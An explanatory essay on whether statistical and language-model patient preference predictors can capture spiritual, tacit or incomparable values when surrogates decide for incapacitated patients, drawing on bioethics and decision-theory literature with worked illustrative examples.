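# Can preference models capture values that are wordless, spiritual or transformative?

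## Deciding for patients who cannot speak, and models that predict their choices

A preference model, whether formal or learned, uses facts about a person to rank a set of options or estimate the probability that the person would choose each one. Economists, pollsters and online shops have long used such models. Since 2007 some bioethicists have argued that hospitals could use them to estimate what a patient who can no longer choose would have chosen. Critics answer that models cannot capture much of what people care about near death, such as religious insight, the love of a family, an experience that turned a life around, or whatever a person conveys with a look.

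*Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients* (Rid and Wendler, 2014) describes a college-educated woman of 57 who is unconscious after a head injury. Her doctors put the chance that she will ever again reason, remember and communicate below 1%. Suppose also that she is on a ventilator, that she never wrote down what she would want, and that her husband and sister disagree about it. The doctors can keep her on the ventilator for months or move to comfort care, which relieves pain and distress and lets her die.

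### Incapacity, surrogates and the standards they follow

A patient lacks decision-making capacity when she cannot understand a treatment choice, weigh it and communicate a decision. The head injury is an extreme example, but incapacity is common and often temporary. Delirium, stroke and some mental illnesses can also cause it. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026), between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack capacity when a key decision is due, and the share may be 40 to 45% among psychiatric inpatients.

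The intended remedy is the advance directive, a document in which a person states how she wants doctors to treat her if she loses capacity. In the United States, the *Quinlan* and *Cruzan* court cases helped to secure the right to refuse life-sustaining treatment in advance, and a 1990 Act required that patients be told they may write a directive. Yet only about one US adult in three has documented any wishes for the end of life, according to KPBS's news report *New Medicare rule could make end-of-life care conversations more common, doctors say* (2026). The proposed rule would require hospitals, from 2028, to report whether they have conversations about end-of-life care on file. One geriatrician KPBS interviewed cautiously supported the rule but worried that it would become a form-filling exercise.

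Even when a patient has written a directive, it may be too vague for the case or deal with a different illness. When it does apply, it has an authority that no guess can have. Funer and Hempeler, drawing on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, argue that writing a directive is an act of choice, much like a competent patient's consent, whereas information about a patient's preferences is only evidence about a choice she has not made.

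Our 57-year-old left no directive, so the decision passes to a surrogate, usually a relative, who decides for a patient who has lost capacity. If the patient named nobody, most US states determine the surrogate by a fixed order of relationships. The surrogate should then apply the standard of substituted judgement and decide as the patient would have decided if able. Under this standard, the husband has to work out what his wife would say if she could wake briefly and understand her prognosis, regardless of what he wants for her or thinks would be good for her.

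Sometimes nobody can work out what the patient would have chosen, because she never had capacity or left no evidence of her values. The surrogate then uses the best-interests standard and picks the option that most promotes the patient's well-being. Funer and Hempeler set out the usual order: expressed wishes, then presumed wishes, then best interests. Presumed wishes and best interests are more closely related than this order suggests. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) point out in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* that what a person prefers is strong evidence of what is good for her, and on some views is part of it. So a surrogate has reason to care about the patient's preferences under either standard.

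In practice, surrogates do not always follow this order. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, an interview study with 26 people who had decided for a patient, five said they decided by the patient's best interests and had no use for a prediction of preferences. Surrogates' own values also seem to influence what they recommend for patients with dementia, according to Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026). Relatives who try to answer as the patient would are wrong in about a third of hypothetical cases.

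Rid and Wendler report that deciding for a patient also causes at least a third of surrogates emotional stress and burden, much of it from doubt about whether they chose rightly. Surrogates who feel sure of the patient's wishes have an easier time, and some say they only carried out a decision that had already been made. A tool that supplied good information about those wishes might therefore help surrogates as well as patients.

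### The P3: predicting from people like the patient

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) made the first proposal of this kind, a simple rule based on published surveys of what Americans want. Most respondents regarded a permanent coma, or any permanent inability to reason, remember or communicate, as no better than death. In one national poll of 1,311 adults, 75% said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Many also wanted life-saving treatment if it gave them even a 1% chance of a state they could accept. If a patient has at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, the rule predicts that she wants life-saving treatment. Otherwise, it predicts that she does not.

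The rule predicts comfort care for the woman on the ventilator, as it would for anyone in her condition, because the only fact it uses about a patient is the prognosis. Though crude, it did about as well as relatives on hypothetical scenarios from earlier studies. But some people would want to be kept alive even in a coma, and the rule predicts the majority's choice for them too. Shalowitz and colleagues recognized this and called for data on who those people are.

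The Patient Preference Predictor (P3, or PPP in some sources) is the plan for collecting and using those data. Rid and Wendler start with a survey of 110 to 130 questions, given to a representative sample of adults in a country or region. The first block of up to 83 questions covers the respondent's age, gender, race, education, income, marital status and children, as well as current health, symptoms of depression, social support, attitudes to death, and experience of intensive care or of incapacitated people. The next six cover general goals, such as prolonging life even if its quality suffers, or staying mentally aware even if that means being in pain.

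The rest of the survey asks for choices. Each respondent reads 10 to 20 scenarios in which he or she has lost capacity, and says whether he or she would want treatment and how strongly. Every scenario combines entries from five domains:

- how badly the patient's thinking is impaired before treatment;
- how burdensome and risky the treatment is;
- which final outcomes are possible;
- how likely each outcome is;
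- how long each outcome would last.

One scenario might describe a high-burden treatment for an unconscious patient, with a good chance of returning to good health for a normal lifespan, a low chance of 6 to 12 months in poor condition, and a slight chance of death. The alternative is always palliative care and death. The domains allow millions of combinations, so the designers have to guess in advance which differences matter to people. They chose to describe burdens and outcomes, and to mention particular procedures mainly as illustrations, because people care about the outcome of a procedure such as ventilation, which is only a means. They made an exception for treatments, such as blood products, that people refuse or want on religious or other grounds.

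This list is relevant to the complaint that such models leave out the deeper things. Two of its 83 items cover religion, one for the respondent's religion and one for its importance. Family appears as marital status, children, living arrangements and a scale of social support. No item concerns gesture or facial expression. Whether two questions about religion are enough is partly an empirical matter, since a coarse variable can predict well if people who give the same answer also make similar choices.

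A statistician would use the answers to fit a model of how the characteristics relate to the choices, including their relative weights and any interactions between them. Rid and Wendler do not specify a statistical method. At the bedside, someone enters the patient's characteristics and medical situation, and the model returns a probability that she would want the treatment.

That person depends heavily on the surrogate, who is the main source of facts about the patient. The husband can easily report his wife's age and gender, but he may not know how much she feared suffering at the end, and if the form asks how religious she was, he may answer with his own faith in mind. The P3 was meant to correct for relatives' errors, but some of those errors re-enter through the data they provide. How much this matters depends on which characteristics best predict choices. Rid and Wendler take some comfort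 from earlier studies in which age, gender and race were important predictors.

The prediction goes to the surrogate and the clinicians together, and only when both the patient's wishes and her clinical interests are unclear. Funer and Hempeler write that the P3's designers had in mind using it as one more thing to discuss, as a weak default that holds unless the surrogate objects, or as a strong default that holds unless there is a compelling reason to think it conflicts with the patient's values. Since a hospital manager might be tempted to bias the tool towards freeing beds, Rid and Wendler want an independent non-profit to run it and to put a version online for anyone to try. They also concede that a probability may not comfort everyone, because a husband who learns that his wife would probably have chosen comfort care also learns how likely it is that she would not have.

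### The P4: predicting from the patient's own words

Many critics of the P3 objected to its evidence more than to its likely accuracy. They argued that a prediction based on what other women of 57 want leaves out this woman's own reasons. The P4, or Personalised Patient Preference Predictor, responds to that objection. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include Rid and Wendler, introduces it with the case of S, a married woman of 26 with severe brain damage from lack of oxygen. After six months she is in a persistent vegetative state and lives on artificial nutrition and hydration. She left no directive, and her husband and parents strongly disagree. A P3 might show that most young women of her background would refuse tube feeding, while a P4, using things S herself wrote and did, might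 predict that she would want it to continue.

The P4 would be a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. Engineers would fine-tune it for one person by training its last few layers further on a smaller, specialised body of text. The model would keep its general language ability, but its output would shift towards the patterns in the new text. Earp and colleagues describe five versions. The first uses what the person has already written, such as emails, blog posts and social media posts, along with treatment decisions in her health records. The second adds her answers to questions about hypothetical treatments. A third, more ambitious version uses discrete choice experiments, perhaps presented as a phone game, in which she picks between options that trade one good against another. In the fourth, relatives answer questions about her after she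 loses capacity. The fifth combines the P4 and P3 approaches by starting from a model already trained on population surveys.

Engineers can give some material more weight than the rest. For example, they can train the model more times on a medical questionnaire than on a shopping history, so that the questionnaire has more influence on the result. A patient could also exclude some sources, such as posts more than ten years old.

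Earp and colleagues mention in passing, as a technical requirement, that the data for a preference model must all be text. They suggest that doctors could record conversations with patients and have software transcribe them. A transcript leaves out the pause before an answer and the expression on the patient's face, unless somebody writes those down too.

Besides the patient's treatment choice, the P4 is meant to predict how she would like others to decide for her, including how far her family should be involved, and how certain and how strong her preferences are. As with the P3, surrogates and clinicians would receive the result and use it within existing law, ideally with the patient's prior permission and otherwise with the surrogate's. Earp and colleagues warn of a danger specific to this kind of model, which can produce fluent, confident sentences even when the evidence is weak, so they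 want the P4 to compute and report its uncertainty.

The P4 was still a proposal in 2026. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues write in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) that they have not finished or formally tested a prototype. Another team, which includes two earlier critics of the idea, has built something similar with somewhat different methods and reported promising first results.

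### What a preference model is, exactly

Both designs produce a number. A standard theory of what such a number means starts with a preference relation, written A ≽ B, which means "this person likes A at least as much as B". For the woman on the ventilator, A is comfort care, B is prolonged ventilation, and C is a two-week trial of ventilation, after which the doctors reassess her.

The theory requires the relation to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that for every pair of options, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, and the person is indifferent between them if both are true. Transitivity means that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. For example, somebody who prefers the trial to comfort care, and comfort care to prolonged ventilation, must prefer the trial to prolonged ventilation.

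When a person's preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, a utility function u can represent them. It gives every option a number so that A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B). One way to construct u is to give each option a point for every option in the set, including itself, that it is at least as good as. If she ranks the trial first, comfort care second and prolonged ventilation third, they score 3, 2 and 1. Transitivity guarantees that a better option never scores lower, and completeness guarantees that every pair is compared. At this stage only the order of the numbers matters, so 100, 2 and 1 would work just as well.

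Completeness is a more demanding condition than it looks because it rules out what philosophers call incomparability, where neither option is better for a person and the two are not equally good either. No utility function of this kind exists for such a person, although a program can still output a number for her.

People also do not choose like clockwork, and nobody who models them knows everything that moves them. So the model treats utility as a fixed part plus a random part. If the random parts of the two options are independent and follow a certain standard distribution (the Gumbel distribution), the probability of choosing A over B comes out as the logistic choice rule:

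P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

Here exp is the exponential function. Economists call this rule the binary logit, and statisticians, who use the same formula to rank chess players, call it the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the utility of comfort care for our patient is 0.8 higher than that of prolonged ventilation. Then exp(−0.8) is about 0.449, and 1/(1 + 0.449) is about 0.69, so the model gives a 69% probability that she would choose comfort care and a 31% probability that she would choose prolonged ventilation. A difference of zero would give 50% for comfort care, and a difference of 2 would give about 88%.

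Under this rule, the size of the difference between two options' numbers matters, not just their order. The probabilities for some choices also determine the probabilities for others. If the trial's number is 0.4 higher than comfort care's, the probability of choosing the trial is 60%. If comfort care's number is in turn 0.8 higher than prolonged ventilation's, the trial's must be 1.2 higher than prolonged ventilation's. The model must then give a 77% probability of choosing the trial over prolonged ventilation, whether or not its data include anyone making that choice.

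For a model built from a survey with one answer per person, the 69% is mostly the share of people with the woman's recorded characteristics who choose comfort care. She may have a firm view that the modeller doesn't know. The number is easy to misread because the same formula could also describe a woman who wavers and would choose comfort care about seven times in ten. A surrogate who hears it will probably want to know which is meant.

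### Three ways to arrive at 69%

Take a demographic model first, of the sort a P3 might use. Since the P3's designers have not fixed a method, assume a logistic regression, in which each characteristic adds to or subtracts from the utility difference. The statistician looks for the coefficients that make the survey's actual answers as probable as possible. With made-up coefficients, the result for comfort care over prolonged ventilation might be:

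u(A) − u(B) = 0.3 + 0.2 (over 50) + 0.2 (college education) + 0.6 (chance of recovery below 1%) − 0.5 (religion very important)

If all four descriptions fit the patient, the sum is 0.8 and the probability is 69%. If her husband, who is not religious, enters that religion did not matter much to her, the last term drops out, the sum rises to 1.3, and the model returns 79%. The model represents her whole religious life by subtracting 0.5 from the sum, which is the average effect among survey respondents who ticked the same box.

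A model of stated values works from the patient's own priorities. While well, she answered a questionnaire or made a series of trade-offs, and the statistician fitted weights to her answers alone. Each treatment then gets a score on each goal, and the model multiplies and adds. The figures are again made up:

| Goal | Her weight | Score of prolonged ventilation | Score of comfort care | Contribution to u(A) − u(B) |
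|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer life | 1.2 | 1 | 0 | −1.2 |
| No dependence on machines | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | +1.5 |
| Freedom from pain | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |

The sum is again 0.8. This time the weights are hers, and anyone can see from them that avoiding machines matters more to her than living longer. But other people chose the list of goals and decided that ventilation scores 0.5 on freedom from pain. The table has no row for staying alive until her son could get home, even if that mattered most to her.

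An adapted language model produces its number differently. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) contains a small working example from a different medical choice. The researchers instruct a language model to represent the values of a user who must decide which of two patients receives a kidney. In the prompt, they list the user's earlier decisions between pairs of patients, each described by age, number of dependent children and drinks per day. They then ask for a choice between two new patients, without fine-tuning the model. For a P4, the model would be fine-tuned on a far larger and messier record and then asked the ventilator question.

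The model computes a score for every word that could come next and converts the scores into probabilities. If the only candidates are "comfort" and "ventilation", the conversion is the logistic rule, and a gap of 0.8 between the scores gives the higher-scoring word a probability of 69%. But these scores apply only to words at one point in one text. The model has no explicit utility function, so an engineer could not look up a stored value for comfort care or a weight for long life. Anyone can calculate the 0.8 from the 69%, as the logarithm of 0.69/0.31, but the model's next answer need not be consistent with that figure. Its answers may favour the trial over comfort care, comfort care over ventilation, and ventilation over the trial. They may also change with the wording of the question. Earp and colleagues accept a critic's observation that the politeness or vocabulary of a prompt can substantially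 affect what such models do, and they reply that people are open to framing effects too.

The same looseness is a large part of the P4's appeal. The other two models use only variables that somebody chose beforehand, so the son on his way home cannot affect the prediction unless there is a variable for him. A language model needs no such list. A letter in which the woman described her own mother's last weeks on a ventilator could change the predicted probability, even if nobody had thought to make that experience a variable. But it is hard to find out afterwards whether the letter did change the probability, and whether it did so for a reason she would recognise.

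### Two questions

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates two elements of *substituted judgement*. One is the counterfactual question of what the patient would have decided in these circumstances if she had capacity. The other is the moral claim that the right decision is the one she would have made. The dispute over preference models also has two parts, whether a model can answer the question and whether the moral claim is true.

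Whether a model can predict a patient's choice is a question of fact, but it is hard to test because the only person who could confirm the answer is unconscious. Earp and colleagues note that even a patient who recovers may not answer as she would have before. Researchers therefore put hypothetical cases to people who still have the capacity to decide and compare their answers with the predictions. If faith or family love shapes choices in ways that the available data do not reflect, the models should do worst on the people for whom these matter most, and a study could check whether they do.

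A model's accuracy does not settle whether its prediction should decide a patient's care. Even if the model were right nearly every time, the husband of the woman on the ventilator could have grounds for saying that it should not make the choice. A model with a modest record could still be useful if he treated its prediction as one piece of evidence and made the decision himself. Somebody who says that love or revelation "cannot be formalised" may mean that the model will get the answer wrong, or that a right answer from a model is not enough.

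## What it means for a value to resist formalisation

Jeffrey Bishop, a physician and philosopher, objects to the P4 for reasons that have little to do with its likely error rate. His commentary, *The Problematic “Existence” of Digital Twins* (2024), appeared in the *American Journal of Bioethics* as one of the responses to the P4 proposal. In their 2026 reply to critics, Earp and colleagues, who disagree with him, summarise his argument in a sentence. Spelled out in steps, with the conclusion that their summary leaves implicit, it goes like this:

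1. A P4 works from static data about the patient and the groups she belongs to.
2. It predicts by projecting those data forward in a straight line.
3. Authentic decisions turn on such things as spiritual insight, existential revelation and the love of family.
4. These things resist formalisation, so no projection of that kind can accommodate them.
5. A P4 therefore cannot tell anyone what the patient would authentically have decided.

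Bishop objects to more than software. In the abstract of a talk, *Can your “digital twin” make your decisions for you?*, he criticises what he calls "formalist ethics", which suits the formal methods of science and engineering. His examples include the principles of bioethics set out by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. He offers instead a Christian view of human beings as creatures, which he finds enacted in the Eucharist. A bigger data set would probably not satisfy him. People who don't share his theology can still ask whether each step of his argument is true.

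Whether the data are static depends on when the engineers stop updating them. *Closed-loop cognitive state control* reports that the US National Academies' definition of a digital twin requires continual updating from the system it represents, and calls a personalised but static version a "digital model". A P4 that engineers trained once and stored would be a digital model in this sense, so Bishop would be right that the machine's data are static, and the P4's designers promise too much when they call it a "digital psychological twin". Engineers could add material from the patient's last weeks of capacity, when her relatives may not have seen her. After that, neither the model nor the relatives get any new statements from her as a competent person. Earp and colleagues reply to Bishop that relatives rely on "static memories" too, though they add in a footnote that human memory keeps reconstructing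 the past. They write that a fixed model is more consistent, but that does not make it more truthful.

The straight line fairly describes a simple demographic model, which adds and subtracts fixed amounts, but not a language model, where the effect of one fact can depend on many others. A letter about the death of the patient's mother might change the prediction only because earlier letters show how close the two were. But Bishop may mean that any such model assumes the patient would have gone on as before. If so, he is objecting that people change, and a more complicated equation would not address that objection.

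Earp and colleagues limit what the P4 has to predict. They agree with another critic, Schwan, that it should look for the treatment most consistent with the patient's values, even if she would have chosen something else. Someone with a morbid fear of needles might have refused an intravenous drug that she needed, but Earp and colleagues don't think her doctors should withhold it for that reason. On this view, the P4 should not try to predict a revelation at the bedside that would overturn her old values. Bishop could fairly answer that, for some people, this late change of heart would be the most authentic decision of their lives.

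A value that cannot be formalised can still be predictable. A hospital needs no formal account of a devout Jehovah's Witness's faith to predict that she will refuse a blood transfusion. Earp and colleagues make the same point about a grandfather who wants no treatment if he is in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery. They argue that it helps to know he wants this even if nobody understands exactly why. A model does need some observable sign that goes along with the value, and whether there is one depends on what "resists formalisation" means.

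### Six claims in one phrase

Applied to the woman on the ventilator, the phrase could mean any of the following:

- The value is missing from the data. Perhaps she prayed every morning and nobody wrote it down. Researchers can answer this by collecting more, and Earp and colleagues note that engineers can now train language models on video and sound as well as text.
- She could not have put it into words. The usual reply is that a model can learn from examples of what she did.
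- She could not have ranked it against other things she valued. More examples will not help if there is no ranking to find, so the model needs some way of representing the gap.
- It does not exist yet, because she would have formed it only when she faced the decision. No earlier record can contain it. A defender of the model has to argue that the wishes she already had are the ones to follow.
- Nobody can know it without the experience. She had never lived on a ventilator and could not know what that would be like for her. Reports from people who have lived on one might help, if their experience is a guide to hers.
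- It counts only if she decides. A perfect prediction would not meet this objection, which calls for a moral argument about whose decision it is.

Bishop's examples can fall under several of these headings at once. A woman's love for her son might be unrecorded, hard to express and impossible to rank against her dread of machines. So a defender of preference models who promises better data answers one complaint but may leave others unanswered.

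### Values nobody can put into words

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who turned to philosophy, gave the best-known account of tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully state. He starts *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a friend's face among thousands, but they usually can't say how. Polanyi thought they attend to the whole face and rely on its features without attending to them. He also describes a police method in which a witness builds a likeness by choosing noses, mouths and other features from a stock of pictures. The witness conveys a good deal about the face but can't say how she matches the pictures to her memory.

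A face-recognition program needs even less from her. Engineers collect many photographs, several of each person, and train a network to turn each photograph into a list of numbers, so that the lists are similar for pictures of the same person and dissimilar for pictures of different people. Nobody specifies what makes a nose distinctive. The trained network can often recognise a newcomer from a single earlier photograph, because it has learned from other people's photographs how faces vary with light, angle and age.

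So a person's inability to state a rule does not show that a model cannot learn it. Earp and colleagues relied on this when they first proposed the P4, which would extract preferences from material in which those preferences are "encoded (if only implicitly)". Our patient may never have stated a view about dependence, but she may have shown one in how she wrote about a neighbour in a nursing home, or by refusing every offer of a lift after an operation.

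But faces are an easy case. Photographs are plentiful and contain much of what a friend uses to recognise someone, and somebody can check whether the program has named the right person. The face will also be nearly the same next week. Taste in films, which people also explain badly, comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, since one person may rate hundreds of films. Earp and colleagues cite work in which language models predicted people's film ratings, but concede that it is "no small leap" from there to life-or-death decisions.

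A value at the other extreme shows in only one choice in a lifetime. Suppose that at 34 the woman gave up a job abroad to nurse her dying mother at home, never explained why, and never faced a similar choice again. She might have acted from love, from a belief about what family members owe each other, or from a horror of people dying in hospital. If a modeller thought these three explanations equally likely before learning of her choice, and each gave a 90% probability that she would make it, the modeller should still think them equally likely afterwards.

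For the ventilator decision, though, the difference between these motives matters a great deal. A horror of hospital deaths might make her 90% likely to choose comfort care, and love might make her 50% likely. A sense of what family members owe each other might make her only 20% likely, because she would think she should hold on until her son arrived. The average is about 53%. These figures are invented, but in general we may know exactly what a person chose and still know almost nothing about what she would do in a different situation.

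Giving that choice more weight does not solve the problem. Starke and Jox, two critics of the P4, worry that a personalised language model may fall back on the views most common in its general training text. Extra training on the personal material could counter that if the material were a large body of letters with a pattern in it. With a single choice, extra training would only raise the probability the model assigns to her having gone home to her mother. Only evidence about other people, such as what daughters who nursed their mothers tend to want for themselves, would then distinguish love from duty as her reason. The P3 uses the same kind of evidence, which is likely to mislead when the person is unusual. If her value would have shown only in the decision that is now due, there is no example of it to train on.

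Her relatives have the same single choice to judge from, but they may have more evidence about it. Her sister may have been in the kitchen when she decided and may remember how she looked.

Research on whether examples are enough in less extreme cases is mixed. Earp and colleagues report a study that built models from interviews with 1,052 people. The models predicted each person's answers to a social survey about 85% as accurately as the person reproduced them two weeks later. *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, a preregistered study across many domains, found that digital twins captured individuals only minimally better than "empty personas", which lack the individual's details. The twins did slightly better at sorting people relative to one another. We can't infer much from either result about a value that leaves a single trace.

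The faces in Polanyi's example are wordless only in practice, since an anatomist could describe one with enough measurements. Some religious writers claim that what they have learned cannot be put into words even in principle. If such a value affected how a person behaved, a model could still learn something about it from the behaviour, but it would not learn the insight itself.

### Options nobody can rank

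Even a person who can say exactly what she cares about may be unable to rank her options. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying home with his elderly mother. He had a good idea of how much he could contribute to the fight and how miserable she would be without him, yet neither option seemed better to him.

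The small-improvement argument is meant to show that the student did not find joining (A) and staying (B) equally good. Suppose he learns that he would be slightly more useful to the Free French than he had thought, and call this improved option A+. He prefers A+ to A. If A and B were equally good, A+ would also have to be better than B, just as an offer of £100.01 beats every offer of £100. But he is as torn between A+ and B as he was between A and B. So A and B were not equally good, and since neither was better, they were incomparable, or "incommensurable" in Wang's terms. The student's preferences are therefore incomplete, and no utility function can represent them.

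The argument rules out equality, but it only assumes that neither option is better. Perhaps one is, and the student can't tell which. A small improvement to one option would then still leave him undecided, because it wouldn't tell him which had been better to begin with. Wang answers that the choice would stay hard even if the student could predict every consequence exactly. That deals with uncertainty about facts, but the student might still be uncertain how much a mother's happiness matters compared with a country's freedom. A minority of philosophers, called epistemicists, hold that all such choices are hard because of this kind of ignorance. Wang disagrees but gives no argument against them. Other philosophers think it may be vague which option is better.

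The philosopher Ruth Chang accepts the small-improvement argument but doubts that its result should be called incomparability. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) she compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and making one of them slightly more creative would not settle it. She then imagines a very bad sculptor, Talentlessi, who is plainly less creative than Mozart, so the two are comparable. Talentlessi improves in tiny steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. Chang holds that no tiny step could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. Mozart and Michelangelo must then be comparable, although neither is better and they are not equal, so she says that they are "on a par". Her argument resembles the paradox of the heap, where taking away one grain never seems to make a difference, and it succeeds only if reasoning by tiny steps is more reliable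 here than it is with heaps.

A logistic model can express neither parity nor incomparability, so both cause it the same trouble. But the two may differ in what a person should do next. According to Wang, Chang thinks it is never intrinsically permissible to settle a case of parity by picking arbitrarily. Wang would happily toss a coin between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, though not in the student's case. Wang and Chang agree that people can often resolve a hard choice by deliberating, and can come to prefer one option without learning any new facts. Wang says that a student who decided in this way to fight would have remade himself.

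If the woman on the ventilator would have settled her choice like that, she had no preference beforehand for anyone to discover. A model could at best predict what she would have decided after deliberating.

### What a probability of 50% leaves open

Suppose a model gives a 50% probability that a patient would choose comfort care over prolonged ventilation. At least three quite different situations could produce that figure. They differ in what would happen if comfort care became slightly better, say because a quieter room was free, and in what her family should do.

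| Her state of mind | Probability of comfort care after the small improvement | What it means for her family |
|---|---|---|
| She is indifferent | Close to 100% | A minor convenience can settle it |
| She has a firm view that the modeller does not know | Still about 50% | They should look for more evidence |
| She cannot rank the two | Still about 50% | More evidence will not reveal a preference, so they need other grounds |

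The more general form of the logistic rule, discussed in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), explains why the first row jumps. It multiplies the difference between the two utilities by β, which measures how reliably a person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always takes the option with the higher utility. If she is indifferent between two options and β is 50, raising the utility of one by 0.1 raises the probability that she chooses it from 50% to 99.3%.

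Researchers could put such questions to people who are still well. The model would then be unable to fit the answers of someone who cannot rank the options. Suppose that over a long questionnaire she chooses ventilation half the time, whether the alternative is comfort care or slightly better comfort care. Given a choice between the two kinds of comfort care, she takes the better one 95% of the time. No set of utilities yields all three figures, because the two even splits require all three options to have the same utility, which would make the last figure 50%.

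A statistician could still fit the rule to her answers. If each comparison has equal weight, the best fit gives her a 34% chance of choosing plain comfort care over ventilation, 66% of choosing the better comfort care over ventilation, and 79% of choosing the better comfort care over the plain kind. A reader would think she leaned towards ventilation in the first case and towards comfort care in the second, when she leaned neither way in both.

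Wang considers several technical ways of spotting hard choices and finds that they fail. One is entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities. It is high at 50/50 and low at 10/90, but equality and uncertainty can spread the probabilities as evenly as incomparability can. Another is to drop the weighting of goals and list every option that no other option beats on all of them (the Pareto-optimal set). For our patient, ventilation is better for length of life and comfort care is better for freedom from pain and from machines, so both make the list whatever she thinks. Wang points out that preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake would also both make such a list.

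Wang accepts that a language model can describe a choice as hard and explain why, and that a model might in theory learn to predict which choices people find incomparable. The obstacle is the data, because records of what people chose rarely show whether they were indifferent, unsure or torn, and Wang doubts that survey respondents could reliably tell these apart. That doubt may be too pessimistic, since a survey could ask whether a small improvement to one option would settle the choice, and then whether more information would. Neither question needs philosophical vocabulary, though people might answer the second badly.

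Wang suggests using several sets of weights, where current systems use one. The suggestion builds on a theory by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. In the model of the woman's stated goals, comfort care came out 0.8 ahead when longer life had a weight of 1.2. If she would accept any weight from 1.2 to 2.6 as reasonable, comfort care's lead ranges from 0.8 down to −0.6, and the program reports a hard choice because different weightings favour different options. An improvement to comfort care worth 0.1 shifts the range to between 0.9 and −0.5, so the choice stays hard, as it should under the small-improvement argument. An improvement worth 0.7 would make every weighting favour comfort care.

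Wang offers this as a conceptual sketch and has not tested it. The difficulty would be finding the range. Weights running from 1.2 to 2.6 could mean that the respondent is ambivalent and regards all of them as reasonable, or that the statistician has too few of her answers. The arithmetic is the same either way, so to find out which is true, somebody would have to ask her about the range itself while she could still answer.

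### Preferences and the reasons behind them

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating preferences as the basic description of what people value in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values). A preference, in the mathematical sense, only ranks two options. The ranking could represent a disposition to choose one option, a liking for it, or a considered judgement in its favour. They call preference a thin concept, unlike thick ones such as health, beauty or honesty, which both describe and evaluate. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and thick values. A model that has only the resulting ranking is unlikely to extend it to new options in ways the person would endorse.

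Their worry applies well to medical decisions, because a patient's situation is almost always new to her. Suppose the woman once said she would choose ventilation over comfort care because she wanted to see her son again. If she now has less than a 1% chance of ever recognising anybody, that reason hardly applies. A model that stored only her ranking would still predict ventilation, while one that stored her reason could predict comfort care. The grandfather who wants no treatment in a coma is an easier case because he stated the conditions himself. When a patient hasn't done that, an accurate prediction can depend heavily on knowing why she wanted something.

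Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. The person evaluates the options separately by each value that matters to her, weighs the values against one another as far as she can, and then decides. The second stage may leave some options unranked. They list several existing tools that could represent such gaps. For example, an interval-valued utility might put comfort care between 0.4 and 1.2 and ventilation between 0.1 and 0.9. Because the ranges overlap, neither option has to rank above the other. A conditional preference network could record that she prefers a trial of ventilation if she is likely to recognise her son afterwards, and comfort care if not.

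They also cite experiments as evidence that people have incomplete preferences, which makes a utility function at best an approximation. They grant that the approximation is useful because it represents many comparisons compactly, and that the alternatives also have limits. Their paper covers many topics briefly and does not claim to settle the matter.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) go further and call for "thick models of value", which would represent what a value is for and how it relates to other values. They argue that a record of choices mixes values with impulse, addiction and social pressure. Someone who puts career before relationships looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or under pressure. They also criticise writing values down as ordinary text for a language model to interpret, because the text doesn't mark which parts express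 values or how those parts support each other. The P4 seems open to both criticisms, because engineers would feed it a person's unsorted writings and it would give the family a preference.

A thick model could record that a person cares about her health in order to be there for her children. Edelman and colleagues want such models to separate lasting values from passing tastes, to include shared norms and commitments to other people, and to apply old values sensibly in new situations. In one of their examples, an AI assistant learns that a user who asks about health means "vitality and joy" rather than the longest possible life. A preference model for patients would need to draw the same distinction.

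Little is known about how well any of this would work. Edelman and colleagues write that early research shows the approach to be viable, but in their own comparison of methods they describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. To find out whether thick models help at the bedside, researchers would have to record people's reasons as well as their choices, then test whether the reasons improve predictions of what those people choose in unfamiliar medical scenarios.

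Language models can already produce what looks like a reason. Earp and colleagues imagine a P4 that cites an email in which a man, saddened after a friend's father had a stroke, wrote that he would never want to be kept alive in that state. His family could check the email and judge how much it should count. But the email might have had little to do with how the model arrived at its prediction.

Stated reasons also bring back the problem of tacit knowledge. The woman who went home to nurse her mother could tell a researcher what she did but might not know why, and if pressed she might invent a reason. A thick model would then apply that false reason to the ventilator case. A model trained only on her conduct would avoid that mistake, but it would have only one choice to learn from.

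## Gesture, facial expression and other wordless evidence

Rzepiński, Deskur-Śmielecka and Chojnicki responded to the P4 proposal in 2024, and Earp and colleagues credit them with the objection that modeling preferences from verbal data alone is an oversimplification, because people also convey what they want with their hands and faces. If the woman on the ventilator used to go quiet and stare at her plate whenever anyone mentioned nursing homes, her letters probably don't record it. Similarly, the sister who was in the kitchen may have seen a look that distinguished love from duty, and no collection of emails contains that look.

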